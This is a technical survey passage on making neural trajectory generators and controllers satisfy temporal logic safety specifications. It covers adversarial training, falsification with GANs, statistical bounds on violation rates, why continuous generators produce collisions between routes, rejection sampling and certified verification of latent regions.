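An adversary does not have to be a network. Craig Innes and Subramanian Ramamoorthy, in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, used a short gradient search instead. Their network receives the starting point, the goal and the positions of nearby objects, and outputs a movement that should resemble a demonstration and satisfy a formula in linear temporal logic. For each training example, the algorithm does the following:

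1. It picks a random input within 0.01 of the original in every coordinate. The starting points and goals lie in a square with sides of length 1.
2. It takes ten gradient steps that change this input to make the formula fail, returning it to the allowed region after each step.
3. It updates the network to imitate the demonstration on the original input and to satisfy the formula on the altered one.

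The constraint loss is zero when a formula holds and positive otherwise. The search minimises the loss of the formula's negation, which reaches zero as soon as the formula fails. Apart from the effects of smoothing, a severe violation therefore lowers this loss no further than a slight one.

Innes and Ramamoorthy trained on 100 demonstrations for each of four requirements and measured the constraint loss on 20 unseen inputs.

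| Requirement | No formula | Formula on training inputs only | Formula with adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an obstacle | 0.0605 | 0.0272 | 0.0192 |
| Visit two points | 0.1390 | 0.0413 | 0.0369 |
| Stay within a horizontal band | 0.0286 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| Stay below a speed limit | 0.0089 | 0.0070 | 0.0069 |

Most of the improvement came from including the formula at all. The search then reduced the loss by a further 29% for the obstacle, 11% for the two points and 1% for the speed limit. Only the horizontal band improved tenfold. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that few training demonstrations left the band, so the network had little chance to learn the rule without new inputs. If so, random changes to the inputs might have worked nearly as well as the gradient search, but they did not test this. They report average losses but not satisfaction rates, so the table does not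 show how many unseen movements still broke the rules.

In *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Leung and Pavone (2022) searched the whole range of situations, not only those near the training data. Their controller steers a simulated car that must spend eight time steps in one region at below 2 metres per second, then enter a goal region and stay there at below 0.5 metres per second, while avoiding an obstacle. The regions' positions vary, and random disturbances affect the steering and acceleration.

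After an initial round of training, their algorithm draws starting states and environments at random and keeps those in which the controller violates the formula. It combines them with a fresh random sample, trains the controller on both, and repeats the search. The loss penalises violations and rewards extra margin, but the reward has only a hundredth of the penalty's weight. A second term keeps the controller close to 32 human demonstrations. Without the demonstrations, training produced a controller that always passed the obstacle on the right and missed the first region whenever it lay to the left.

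More rounds of search and retraining moved the distribution of robustness upwards in a sample of 512 trajectories. After five rounds, the controller satisfied the formula in 91% of 100 random trials. Leung and Pavone give no success rate for a controller trained without the search, so this figure doesn't show how much the search helped. They reached 100% by also adjusting the controller's weights during each run whenever simulations predicted a violation. In one environment outside the training range, the retrained controller still violated the formula, with a robustness of −0.29, and this adjustment raised the robustness to 0.42.

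Random search is simple but needs more simulations as the controller improves. If 9% of situations lead to failure, it needs about 11 simulations to find a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it needs about 1,000. A gradient search can find rare failures with fewer simulations, but it may stop at a situation that is worse than similar ones but not the worst overall.

For a trajectory GAN, the equivalent method would search for scenes and latent inputs that lead to violations and apply the robustness penalty to those. The search would need to use only latent inputs that are reasonably likely under the sampling distribution, since an input that almost never occurs is weak evidence about typical output. Like the penalty itself, this training would suit a planner better than a predictor.

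### Training a generator to produce failures

The same idea can help test a finished system by falsification, in which the system stays fixed and a generator learns to find inputs that make it fail. Jarkko Peltomäki and Ivan Porres describe one such method, OGAN (online GAN), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*.

One test system is a simulated automatic transmission. Its inputs are throttle and brake signals lasting 30 seconds. Each signal can change only every five seconds, so 12 numbers describe a complete test. The generator turns a latent input into these 12 numbers, and a simulator runs the test and returns the resulting signals. One specification requires the car's speed to stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds.

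The simulator is a black box and gives no gradient with respect to its input. OGAN therefore trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the robustness of a test from the test itself. Peltomäki and Porres call it a discriminator, but it does not distinguish real data from generated data. The method works in a loop:

1. Run a batch of random tests, 75 in most of the experiments, and record their robustness.
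2. Train a new surrogate on all the results so far.
3. Hold the surrogate's weights fixed and train a new generator to make the predicted robustness as low as possible.
4. Generate candidate tests until one has a low enough predicted robustness. The acceptance threshold starts at zero and rises after each candidate, reaching 0.40 after ten.
5. Run the chosen test on the real system, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

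The loop stops when a test violates the specification or the budget runs out. If the surrogate wrongly predicts a low score for some tests, the generator is likely to produce one of them. Running that test gives the correct score, which is used to train the next surrogate. OGAN starts without any data from the system. The surrogate need not be accurate everywhere: its average error was often between 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it still directed the search towards failures.

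OGAN also has to avoid the scale problem. Consider a requirement that either the speed stays below 50 for ten seconds or the engine exceeds 2,700 revolutions per minute at some point. If the speed peaks at 5 and the engine at 1,000, the exact robustness is 45, which comes from the speed condition. Dividing by 2,100, the largest possible engine margin, would give 0.02 and make the test look close to failure. OGAN instead divides by the largest possible margin of the condition that determined the robustness. Here that margin is 50, so the result is 0.9.

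The table compares OGAN with purely random testing. Each figure is the share of 50 runs that found a failure within 300 simulations.

| Requirement | Random tests | OGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Car stays below speed 120 for 20 seconds | 0% | 82% |
| Car stays below speed 50 if its engine stays below 2,700 rpm | 4% | 92% |
| Car stays below speed 80 if its engine stays below 4,500 rpm | 86% | 88% |
| Pacemaker delivers between 8 and 15 beats in 10 seconds | 32% | 92% |
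| Fighter jet's safety system prevents it from hitting the ground | 0% | 36% |
| The last two cars in a line of five repeatedly keep a minimum gap | 0% | 0% |

OGAN gave the largest gains where failures were rare but the surrogate could learn which direction led to them. It also took longer per test, because on most benchmarks it spent more than half its time training the networks. Random testing may therefore be better when simulations are very fast.

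Peltomäki and Porres also compared OGAN with tools from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verifying such systems, and concluded that its performance matches the state of the art. They left out easy benchmarks and those that at most one tool could solve. OGAN failed on the two hard benchmarks they omitted, so the conclusion holds for problems of medium difficulty.

The generator's starting point can also affect the results. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2022) reports an earlier experiment that tested the transmission against a combination of three requirements. OGAN found a failure in all 50 runs, after an average of 22.8 simulations, 20 of which were random. Peltomäki and Porres explain that a newly trained generator tends to output values near the middle of each range. This makes the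 throttle and brake nearly constant, and nearly constant signals easily violate these requirements.

### Generating many different failures

OGAN needs to find only one failure, and its generator tends to produce similar tests. A developer may want varied failures, because they help to identify the underlying fault. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2024) therefore introduced WOGAN, which trains a Wasserstein GAN to imitate the uniform distribution over all failing inputs.

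WOGAN again trains a generator adversarially to imitate examples, but the examples are failing tests instead of recorded behaviour. No failing tests are available at the start, so the algorithm collects data by running tests, as OGAN does. Peltomäki and Porres report that the trained generators' tests were typically as varied as random ones and had much lower robustness. The generators also compared favourably with competition tools at finding failures. The trained generators can then supply further tests for field trials or for a modified version of the system.

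An earlier version of WOGAN ranked among the best tools in two competitions for testing self-driving cars in simulation, and WOGAN came first in one for testing drones. Those rankings were based on the tests WOGAN ran during training, so they are not evidence about the finished generators. Peltomäki and Porres note that a trained generator may fail to produce any violating test even when one exists. A user also cannot easily check that the generator covers every kind of failure, because that would require knowing all the failing inputs.

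### When a search finds no failure

A failing test proves that at least the simulated system violates the formula, because anyone can rerun the test and check the result, whichever method produced it. The experiments with OGAN give direct evidence against concluding that a system satisfies the formula when a search finds no failing test.

In the benchmark with five cars, OGAN found no failure in 30,000 simulations, split into ten runs of 1,500 and 50 runs of 300. Another tool, FORESEE, found a failure in nine of ten runs with a budget of 1,500 simulations each. The scaling of the robustness scores may be one reason for OGAN's difficulty. In 10,000 random tests, the scaled robustness never exceeded 0.008, so the surrogate had little variation to learn from.

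The choice of algorithm can change the answer even when the requirement is simple. In their 2022 paper, Peltomäki and Porres used a test problem with three functions of three numbers, where all three functions must stay positive. Two of them never fall below 5, and the third is negative only near one point. The failing region occupies about 0.07% of the input space, so 80 random tests would find it only about 6% of the time. They gave three versions of OGAN a budget of 80 tests and ran each version 50 times:

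- A version that saw only the lowest of the three scores found a failure in 32% of runs.
- A version with a separate generator and surrogate for each function found one in 78%.
- A version that usually trained only one of these pairs at a time, favouring those that had produced the lowest scores, found one in 92%.

So the simplest version missed an existing failure in about two out of three runs. The scale problem recurs here because the two functions that cannot fail will often have the lowest score and can draw the search towards their own minimum.

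Repeating a search helps only if each run has a reasonable chance of success. OGAN found a particular failure of the fighter jet in 36% of its runs, so ten independent runs would all miss it about 1% of the time. For the five-car benchmark, more runs of OGAN would probably have found nothing. On a new system, nobody knows in advance which case applies.

The search also covers only the inputs its designers allow. In the car-following game of Bortolussi and colleagues, the leader's acceleration stays between −5 and 5 metres per second squared, so the game cannot show what happens when a leader brakes harder. Within that range, a better test would fix the defender's weights and run a separate falsifier to minimise the exact robustness of the whole trajectory. This search would avoid the original attacker's bias towards small reductions in every window, but it could still miss a failure.

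Independent random tests are less likely than a falsifier's tests to find a rare failure, but a long series of passes can put a statistical upper bound on the system's failure rate under the conditions sampled. A falsifier's tests cannot provide that bound because they are not a representative sample.

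## What a trained-in penalty can guarantee

Suppose an engineer trains a trajectory GAN with a robustness penalty, and by the end of training the average penalty has fallen to 0.01 metres. It is tempting to conclude that the generated trajectories satisfy the formula. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- The training program computes the penalty from exact robustness, not from a smoothed score.
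- The average over the training batches matches the average over new trajectories.
- A small average penalty means that few trajectories violate the formula.
- A generator that rarely violates the formula never does.

The conclusion is also ambiguous and could mean any of the claims below. To be conservative, we count a robustness of exactly zero as a violation here.

| Claim | In symbols | What it still allows |
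|---|---|---|
| Low average violation | $\mathbb{E}[\max(0,-\rho)]\le m$ | any number of small violations, and a few large ones |
| Bounded violation probability | $P(\rho\le 0)\le\varepsilon$ | violations of any size in a share $\varepsilon$ of trajectories |
| Satisfaction for every latent input | $\rho(G(X,z))>0$ for every $z$, in one scene $X$ | violations in other scenes |
| Satisfaction for every scene | $\rho(G(X,z))>0$ for every $z$ and every $X$ in a stated set | violations in scenes outside the set |

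The first two claims average over both scenes and latent inputs, so they can hold even if the generator always fails in one rare kind of scene. The third claim covers a single scene. Giacomarra and colleagues define a generator's satisfaction probability as the probability that a latent input produces a trajectory that satisfies the formula. They extend this definition to generators that take the scene as input, but only for a fixed scene, so a proof for one street does not carry over to another.

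### From the average penalty to the violation rate

Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large if its mean is small. For the size of the violation, $V=\max(0,-\rho)$, and any positive $a$,

$$P(V\ge a)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[V]}{a}$$

If the mean violation is 1 centimetre, at most 2% of trajectories violate the formula by 50 centimetres or more, and at most 10% by 10 centimetres or more. But every trajectory could still leave the lane by 1 centimetre. A small mean therefore rules out frequent large violations but not frequent small ones.

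Penalising robustness below a positive margin $\delta$ closes this gap. A trajectory that violates the formula then adds at least $\delta$ to the penalty, however small the violation is, so

$$P(\rho\le 0)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\delta-\rho)]}{\delta}$$

With a margin of 0.5 metres and a mean penalty of 0.01, at most 2% of trajectories violate the formula. The hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers, limits their error rate in the same way. The table compares three generators with the same average violation. In the last two, every trajectory that doesn't violate the formula satisfies it by at least 0.5 metres.

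| Violations | Mean of $\max(0,-\rho)$ | Mean of $\max(0,\,0.5-\rho)$ | Limit on the violation rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every trajectory, by 1 cm | 0.01 | 0.51 | none | 100% |
| 1% of trajectories, by 1 m | 0.01 | 0.015 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.1% of trajectories, by 10 m | 0.01 | 0.0105 | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Smoothing weakens the limit. If the smoothed score can exceed exact robustness by up to $c$, a violating trajectory may add as little as $\delta-c$ to the penalty, so the limit's denominator shrinks by $c$. For a log-sum-exp "eventually" with $\beta=10$, $c$ is 0.16 over five time steps, which raises the limit from 2% to 2.9%. Over 50 steps, $c$ is 0.39 and the limit is 9%. If $c$ is as large as the margin $\delta$, the mean penalty gives no limit.

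The margin also changes what the generator learns to do. Under the stop-area rule of Li and colleagues, a car that starts 10.3 metres from a crossing may drive at any speed. At 5 metres per second, that part of the rule has robustness 0.3. With a margin of 0.5, the car incurs a penalty of 0.2, which it could avoid only by driving below half a metre per second. A larger margin can therefore raise the mean penalty even for trajectories that satisfy the formula comfortably in practice, so it does not always give a better limit.

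### Why the mean needs new samples

The means in these inequalities are taken over everything the finished generator could produce. The average in a training log is usually lower, because training draws new latent inputs at each step but reuses the same scenes, and it adjusts the weights to lower the penalty in those scenes. A generator could learn to avoid the obstacles in 20,000 recorded scenes without learning to avoid obstacles in general.

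Choosing between versions adds a further bias. If an engineer saves 20 versions of the generator and keeps the one with the lowest penalty on a validation set, that penalty is low partly by luck. To get an unbiased estimate, the engineer must freeze the weights, draw new latent inputs, and compute exact robustness on scenes that weren't used in training or selection.

Even then, a sample mean can miss rare, large violations. Suppose one trajectory in 5,000 violates the formula by 50 metres and the rest satisfy it. The true mean violation is 0.01 metres, but 82% of samples of 1,000 trajectories contain no violation and so give a mean of zero. Counting violations is more reliable than averaging their sizes, because no single trajectory can change the count by more than one.

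### What a test without violations proves

Suppose a frozen generator produces 1,000 independent trajectories and all of them satisfy the formula. If the true violation rate is $q$, the probability of this result is $(1-q)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% at $q\approx 0.3\%$. The test therefore rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. But it does not rule out a rate of 0.3%, at which another 1,000 trajectories would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one violation. So a clean test is weak evidence that the next test of the same size will be clean.

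| Trajectories tested, none violating | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% |

When none of the tested trajectories violates the specification, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is roughly three divided by the number tested, or 0.3% for 1,000 trajectories. A planner that generates ten trajectories per second produces 36,000 in an hour, so a rate of 0.3% would mean an average of 108 violations per hour. Lowering the limit to one violation per hour would take about 108,000 test trajectories without a violation.

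The same calculation, known as the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson bound, also works if the test finds violations. One violation in 1,000 trajectories gives an upper limit of 0.47%, and five give about 1.0%. The bound assumes that the trajectories are independent and come from the same distribution as those in later use, and that the engineer did not choose the sample size in response to the results. It holds regardless of the network, the training loss or the formula.

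Tests on a small number of scenes easily break the independence condition. For example, 50 scenes with 20 latent inputs each give 1,000 trajectories. If the scene alone determines whether the generator violates the formula, these count as only 50 independent tests, and the upper limit on the violation rate is 5.8% instead of 0.3%.

Repeated testing also weakens the evidence. A generator with a violation rate of 0.3% passes a test of 1,000 trajectories 5% of the time. If an engineer retrains it 20 times without improving it and tests each version on a new sample, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes.

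Conformal prediction gives a lower bound on robustness itself. The engineer computes the robustness of, say, 999 test trajectories and sorts the scores. If the next trajectory comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the probability that it falls below the tenth-lowest score is at most 10 in 1,000. If the tenth-lowest score is 0.12 metres, the engineer can predict that the next trajectory's robustness will be at least 0.12 metres. Predictions made this way are right at least 99% of the time.

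This method assumes only that the test trajectories and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent trajectories from one distribution meet this condition. The 99% is an average over possible test samples as well as new trajectories, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold that later trajectories miss more than 1% of the time. The binomial bound instead gives a confidence level for the limit computed from a single sample.

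### When the scenes change

Both methods give a single figure for a mixture of scenes. Suppose 1% of test scenes contain a van parked in a narrow street, and the generator violates the formula in 20% of its trajectories for those scenes and in none of its trajectories for other scenes. The overall violation rate is 0.2%. In a district where 30% of scenes contain such a van, the same generator's rate is 6%.

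An engineer who knows how much the mix of scenes can change can still calculate an upper limit on the violation rate. If no kind of scene becomes more than $r$ times as common as in the test, the violation rate rises by at most a factor of $r$, which is 30 in this example. The test gives no limit for kinds of scene it did not include. Test scenes from nuScenes, for example, support a limit only for streets like those in its two cities.

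A planner can also change the mixture of scenes it encounters. If its trajectories keep the car close to the lane edge, the next scene starts from there, and recordings of human drivers may contain few such scenes. So an engineer can estimate the violation rate in use only by letting the planner control the car, at least in simulation.

### Paths on both sides of an obstacle

More training and testing can push the violation rate down, but for some formulas the rate cannot reach zero even in one fixed scene. Suppose a robot has to cross a yard and reach a goal region on the far side. A crate stands in the middle, and the robot must stay outside a circle of radius 1 metre around its centre. If the generator produces paths on both sides of the crate, it must also produce paths that violate the formula:

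1. Choose a latent input $z_L$ whose path passes the crate on the left and another, $z_R$, whose path passes on the right.
2. Join them by a straight line in the latent space. A Gaussian covers the whole space, so every point on the line is a possible latent input.
3. Move along the line from $z_L$ to $z_R$. The network's layers and the motion model are continuous functions, so the path changes gradually from the left one to the right one, without jumping.
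4. If every path along the way reaches the goal, the moving path has to sweep across the crate, and some latent input $z^*$ gives a path through the forbidden circle. If a path does not reach the goal, it violates the formula for that reason.
5. Robustness is negative at $z^*$ and, if the predicates are continuous, changes continuously with the path. It must therefore be negative for all latent inputs in a small ball around $z^*$.
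6. A Gaussian gives every such ball a positive probability, so the generator violates the formula with positive probability.

These steps hold for any penalty weight. A higher weight changes which continuous function training finds, but no continuous function can produce both kinds of path without also producing violating paths between them. The earlier calculation of the penalised optimum was for a generator that could produce any distribution, so it does not include this limit.

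The argument needs several conditions, one of which is that the formula requires the robot to get past the crate. If the robot only had to avoid the crate, the left path could shrink until the robot stopped short, then grow again on the right, and every intermediate path would satisfy the formula. *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions* (2026) includes a similar condition in its definition of a homotopy class, which is that the paths share the same endpoints. Two such collision-free paths belong to one class if one can change continuously into the other without touching an obstacle.

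The time steps must also be short. If the robot moves less than 2 metres between states, it cannot cross the centre of the circle without a state inside it. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with half-second steps moves 5 metres per step, so it could cross the circle with no state inside. The path would then satisfy a formula evaluated only at those states.

The obstacle must also have some width. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (Luzi, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2020) gives an example in which it has none. The data follow a Gaussian distribution with zero removed. A generator that returns its latent input unchanged reproduces these data perfectly, because the one forbidden value has a probability of zero.

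Luzi and colleagues proved that when data lie on separate closed sets, a continuous generator produces some outputs outside those sets. In their proof, the latent inputs that give valid outputs form a closed set made of several separate parts. Such a set cannot fill a connected latent space, so the remaining inputs form an open region with positive probability. The proof assumes that the generator reaches more than one of the sets, a condition missing from the theorem. For example, a generator that produces only left-hand paths need not produce any violations.

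Most scenes with obstacles meet the basic condition that the possible paths form separate sets. In *Manifold Sampling via Entropy Maximization* (2026), each obstacle splits the paths into those that pass above it and those that pass below, so $n$ obstacles give up to $2^n$ separate sets.

### How many paths must fail

The violating share depends on how sharply the generator switches sides. Assume that the robot draws level with the crate at the same time step in every path. Let $D$ be the 2-metre gap between the nearest permitted positions on the left and the right, and let $L$ be the generator's steepness, the most that the robot's sideways position can change per unit of latent input. An inequality that Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved for Gaussian latent inputs gives the minimum. If a share $s$ of paths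 passes on the right, the violating share is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(s)+\frac{D}{L}\right)-s$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a generator that uses both sides equally often, this works out as $2\Phi(D/2L)-1$.

| Steepness $L$ (metres per unit of latent input) | Smallest possible share of violating paths |
|---|---|
| 2 | 38% |
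| 20 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 0.40% |
| 2,000 | 0.04% |

A robustness penalty can therefore reduce these violations by making the switch steeper. However, engineers often limit the steepness of GANs to stabilise training, and Salmona and colleagues describe a provable trade-off between this stability and a good fit to separated data. The penalty can also favour one side. At a steepness of 20, a generator that sends only 1% of its paths to the right can have a violation rate as low as 0.3%, compared with 4.0% for an even split.

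Random tests can easily miss a steep switch. If a generator with a steepness of 2,000 violates the specification as rarely as that steepness allows, a random test of 1,000 paths finds no violation about two times out of three. A directed search is much faster. It starts with two latent inputs 2 units apart, one that produces a left-hand path and one that produces a right-hand path. It repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends still produce paths on opposite sides. It must find a violating path within 11 tests, because after 11 halvings the ends would be less than 0.001 units apart, too close for their paths to differ by 2 metres.

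The effect appears in trained networks too. In *MG-GAN*, Dendorfer, Elflein and Leal-Taixé (2021) found that a single generator trained on pedestrians at junctions produced implausible paths between the left turn, the right turn and the path straight ahead. On synthetic data with known possible paths, the single generator had a precision of 0.46, meaning that less than half of its output fell within the range of possible paths. Not all of the remainder is due to continuity, since a generator can also be inaccurate.

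In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) measured the switches directly in four navigation tasks with obstacles. They used flow matching, which, like a GAN, applies a continuous function to random noise to produce a path. They took noise inputs that led to different routes and examined the inputs between them.

| Task | Routes in the data | Relative steepness of the switch | Invalid share between routes | Success rate |
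|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | negligible | 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | negligible | 0.99 |
| Radial | 16 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Tasks with steeper switches had fewer invalid paths and more success, as the theory predicts. But the two tasks with gentle switches also had far more routes, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from steepness and how much from the difficulty of learning 16 routes.

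Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models handled separated data better in their experiments. A diffusion model's many moderately smooth steps can combine into a very steep transition. Its output is still a continuous function of its Gaussian noise, so the six-step argument above also applies, although the share of trajectories that violate the specification may be tiny.

### Ways to avoid the violations in between

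The simplest solution is for all paths to pass on the same side. Sometimes the formula already requires this. In the parked van example, the lane requirement rules out passing on the right, so all satisfying paths go left and the argument does not apply. In other scenes, the generator may drop a side during training. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) explains that a GAN may fail to cover part of the data in order to produce fewer outputs between the sets. *Topological Motion Planning Diffusion* (2026) describes a similar effect in diffusion planners, where strict safety constraints tend to push all samples into the nearest corridor.

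A planner may need only one good side, but a predictor that drops the right-hand paths will miss a car that passes on the right. Even for a planner, using one side per scene can cause collisions in some scenes instead of at some latent inputs. Suppose the generator receives the crate's position as a number and passes on whichever side has more room. If the crate moves gradually from the left of the yard to the right while the latent input stays fixed, the path has to switch sides. Because the generator is also continuous in the crate's position, the path hits the crate for some positions in between. Always passing on the same side would avoid this, but only where that side stays open.

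Another option is to add a discrete latent input, such as a coin flip that selects left or right. This splits the latent space into two disconnected parts, so violations no longer have to occur, but the generator still has to learn to use the coin flip to choose a side. In tests by Dendorfer and colleagues, a single generator with a discrete latent input did not learn to match the input's values to the different routes, and it still produced many implausible paths.

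They had more success with several generators and a second network that chooses between them according to the scene. Precision rose from 0.46 to 0.77, and recall, the share of possible paths that the model covers, rose from 0.48 to 0.95. With several generators but neither the selecting network nor a classifier that encourages each generator to specialise, precision fell to 0.37. Khayatkhoei and colleagues also stress the choice between generators. If there are fewer generators than separate sets, at least one generator has to cover several sets and produces outputs between them. If there are more, using them all equally can distort the distribution.

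The remaining option is to truncate the latent space, discarding inputs that lead to invalid outputs. Luzi and colleagues proved that this can reproduce the data exactly if the generator already has the right proportions within the valid sets. They advise against it in practice, partly because nobody can confirm that the proportions are right.

In *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) truncate without knowing which outputs are valid, by rejecting those at which the generator is steepest. These outputs are likely to lie between the sets. In a test with nine separate clusters of points, keeping the least steep 70% of outputs gave almost perfect precision. For images of handwritten digits, keeping 80% raised precision from 91.2% to 93.3% but lowered recall from 93.7% to 91.8%. Steepness is only a proxy for validity, and it is unnecessary with an STL formula,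 because each trajectory can be accepted or rejected by its exact robustness.

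## Checking, certifying and correcting generated trajectories

The simplest way to enforce a formula is to evaluate it on every finished trajectory. The program keeps the trajectory if its exact robustness is positive, and otherwise draws a new latent input for the same scene and tries again. This method, called rejection sampling, makes the formula a hard constraint for any generator, because the program returns only trajectories that pass the check.

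### Redrawing until the formula holds

Redrawing does not distort the trajectories that remain. Let $p$ be the satisfaction rate in the scene and $A$ any set of satisfying trajectories. The first accepted trajectory comes from $A$ on draw $k$ if the first $k-1$ draws violate the formula and the next one lies in $A$, so the total probability is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{k-1}\,P(s\in A)=\frac{P(s\in A)}{p}$$

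The trajectories that pass the check follow the generator's own distribution, conditional on satisfying the formula. If satisfying trajectories passed an obstacle on the left twice as often as on the right before the check, they still do afterward. Like the robustness penalty, this filter suits planners better than predictors.

The average number of draws is $1/p$, and the probability that $n$ draws all fail is $(1-p)^n$.

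| Satisfaction rate | Average number of draws | Draws needed for a 99.9% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 2 |
| 47% | 2.1 | 11 |
| 8% | 12.5 | 83 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6,905 |

A robustness penalty works well with a final check because the penalty reduces the number of draws needed and the check removes the remaining violations.

An average satisfaction rate can hide how many draws difficult scenes need. Suppose the rate is 90% in each of 99 scenes and 0.1% in one more. The overall rate is 89%, which suggests about 1.1 draws per satisfying trajectory, but the true average across scenes is about 11, mostly because the difficult scene needs about 1,000.

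Redrawing fails if the planner runs out of time before it finds a satisfying trajectory. If 8% of draws satisfy the formula and the planner has time for 20, this happens in 19% of cases. If no latent input gives a satisfying trajectory, redrawing always fails. In either case the planner needs a fallback, such as braking to a stop, and should check that too, since a car that stops in the middle of a junction may violate the formula.

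### Certified guidance

Giacomarra and colleagues avoid the repeated draws by finding regions of the latent space in which every input provably gives a satisfying trajectory. They then sample only from those regions, without changing the generator's weights. They call this certified guidance, and it works as follows:

1. Fix the scene, which in their experiments means the starting position. Draw a random latent input and adjust it by gradient ascent on the robustness of its trajectory.
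2. Place a small box around the result, extending 0.01 in both directions along every latent coordinate.
3. Use a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's output, to test whether the formula is true for every latent input in the box.
4. If it is, extend the box by another 0.005 in each direction and test again. Stop when the proof fails or the box meets an earlier one, and keep the largest certified box.
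5. Repeat from other random starting points. The experiments allowed up to 20 boxes for a GAN and five for a diffusion model.

(Their printed pseudocode tests each box only after the enlargement that failed, so it would discard every box. Their text makes the intended procedure clear.)

To sample from the certified boxes, the program first chooses a box with probability proportional to its share of the original Gaussian. If box $B_i$ runs from $l_j^i$ to $u_j^i$ along coordinate $j$, and there are $k$ coordinates, that share is

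$$p(B_i)=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\left[\Phi(u_j^i)-\Phi(l_j^i)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The program then draws each coordinate from a normal distribution truncated to the box. Because the boxes do not overlap, this gives the original latent distribution restricted to them. Any two certified latent inputs keep their relative likelihood.

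### How the verifier proves a box

No program can test the infinitely many latent inputs in a box one by one. The verifier instead computes a range that must contain every possible output. A small example shows why the method of computing that range matters. Suppose a generator has one latent input $z$ between −1 and 1, and outputs the sideways offset

$$y=\max(0,z+1)-\max(0,z)$$

in metres. The true offset always lies between 0 and 1, so the car stays within 1.5 metres of the lane centre. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 2. That range is too wide to prove the lane requirement, because it combines the largest value of one term with the smallest value of the other, which occur at different values of $z$.

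Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared dependence on $z$ by placing each nonlinear term between two straight lines. Here $z+1$ is never negative, so the first term is exactly $z+1$. The second term lies between $z$ and $(z+1)/2$. Subtracting gives

$$\frac{z+1}{2}\;\le\; y\;\le\; 1$$

which puts the offset between 0 and 1 and proves the requirement. Giacomarra and colleagues used a linear relaxation method called CROWN, from the software library auto_LiRPA, after finding that interval bounds were too loose to be useful.

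The same bounds must also pass through the formula. Giacomarra and colleagues attach the formula's true-or-false evaluation to the end of the generator, so that the verifier treats both as one network. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) bounds each predicate at each time step, then applies the formula's minimums and maximums to the lower bounds. This step adds no looseness to the predicate bounds for an "always", but it can for an "eventually". If half the latent inputs in a box reach the goal only at step 10 and the other half only at step 11, the lower bound is negative at both steps. The proof then fails even though every trajectory reaches the goal, but it may succeed on each half separately.

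Linear relaxation is sound but incomplete, so it never certifies a box that contains a violation, but it can fail to certify one that doesn't. Soundness here assumes exact arithmetic, and computers round numbers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that results very close to a boundary can change with the details of how a computer runs the network. Certifying a small positive robustness margin would give some protection against such errors.

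### Results on four planning tasks

Giacomarra and colleagues tested four tasks:

- In the maze task, the path has to go around a U-shaped maze without touching the walls.
- In the crossroads task, a car has to stay on the road and turn left.
- In the obstacle task, the path has to reach a goal without hitting any of four obstacles.
- In the city task, a drone has to fly between buildings.

A conventional path planner supplied the training data, and the GANs used a Wasserstein objective. The table gives the share of generated trajectories that satisfied the formula, calculated from the number of draws needed to get 200 that did. "Guided" means each sample came from its own gradient search, without a proof.

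| Model | Maze | Crossroads | Obstacles | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, original | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| GAN, guided | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GAN, certified | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diffusion model, original | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.09 | – |
| Diffusion model, guided | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.56 | – |
| Diffusion model, certified | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

No training trajectory in the maze or obstacle task hit anything, yet the original GANs violated the formula 92% and 89% of the time, respectively, so the networks introduced these violations. In the crossroads task, the violations came at least partly from the training data, which include left turns, right turns and straight paths. The formula accepts only left turns, so even a GAN that reproduced the data perfectly would often violate it.

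The guided GAN scored 1.00 in the maze tests, but this doesn't guarantee the same score on more samples, and the same method failed 28% of the time at the crossroads. The certified scores follow from the proofs, so they would hold for any number of samples.

The diffusion results come from easier conditions. To keep verification manageable, Giacomarra and colleagues used only six denoising steps and shorter trajectories, and they relaxed the formulas so that the gradient search could succeed. They could not certify a diffusion model for the drone. They also had to use a deterministic sampler, which draws random noise only at the start, because an ordinary diffusion sampler adds fresh noise at each step and can produce many different trajectories from the same initial latent input.

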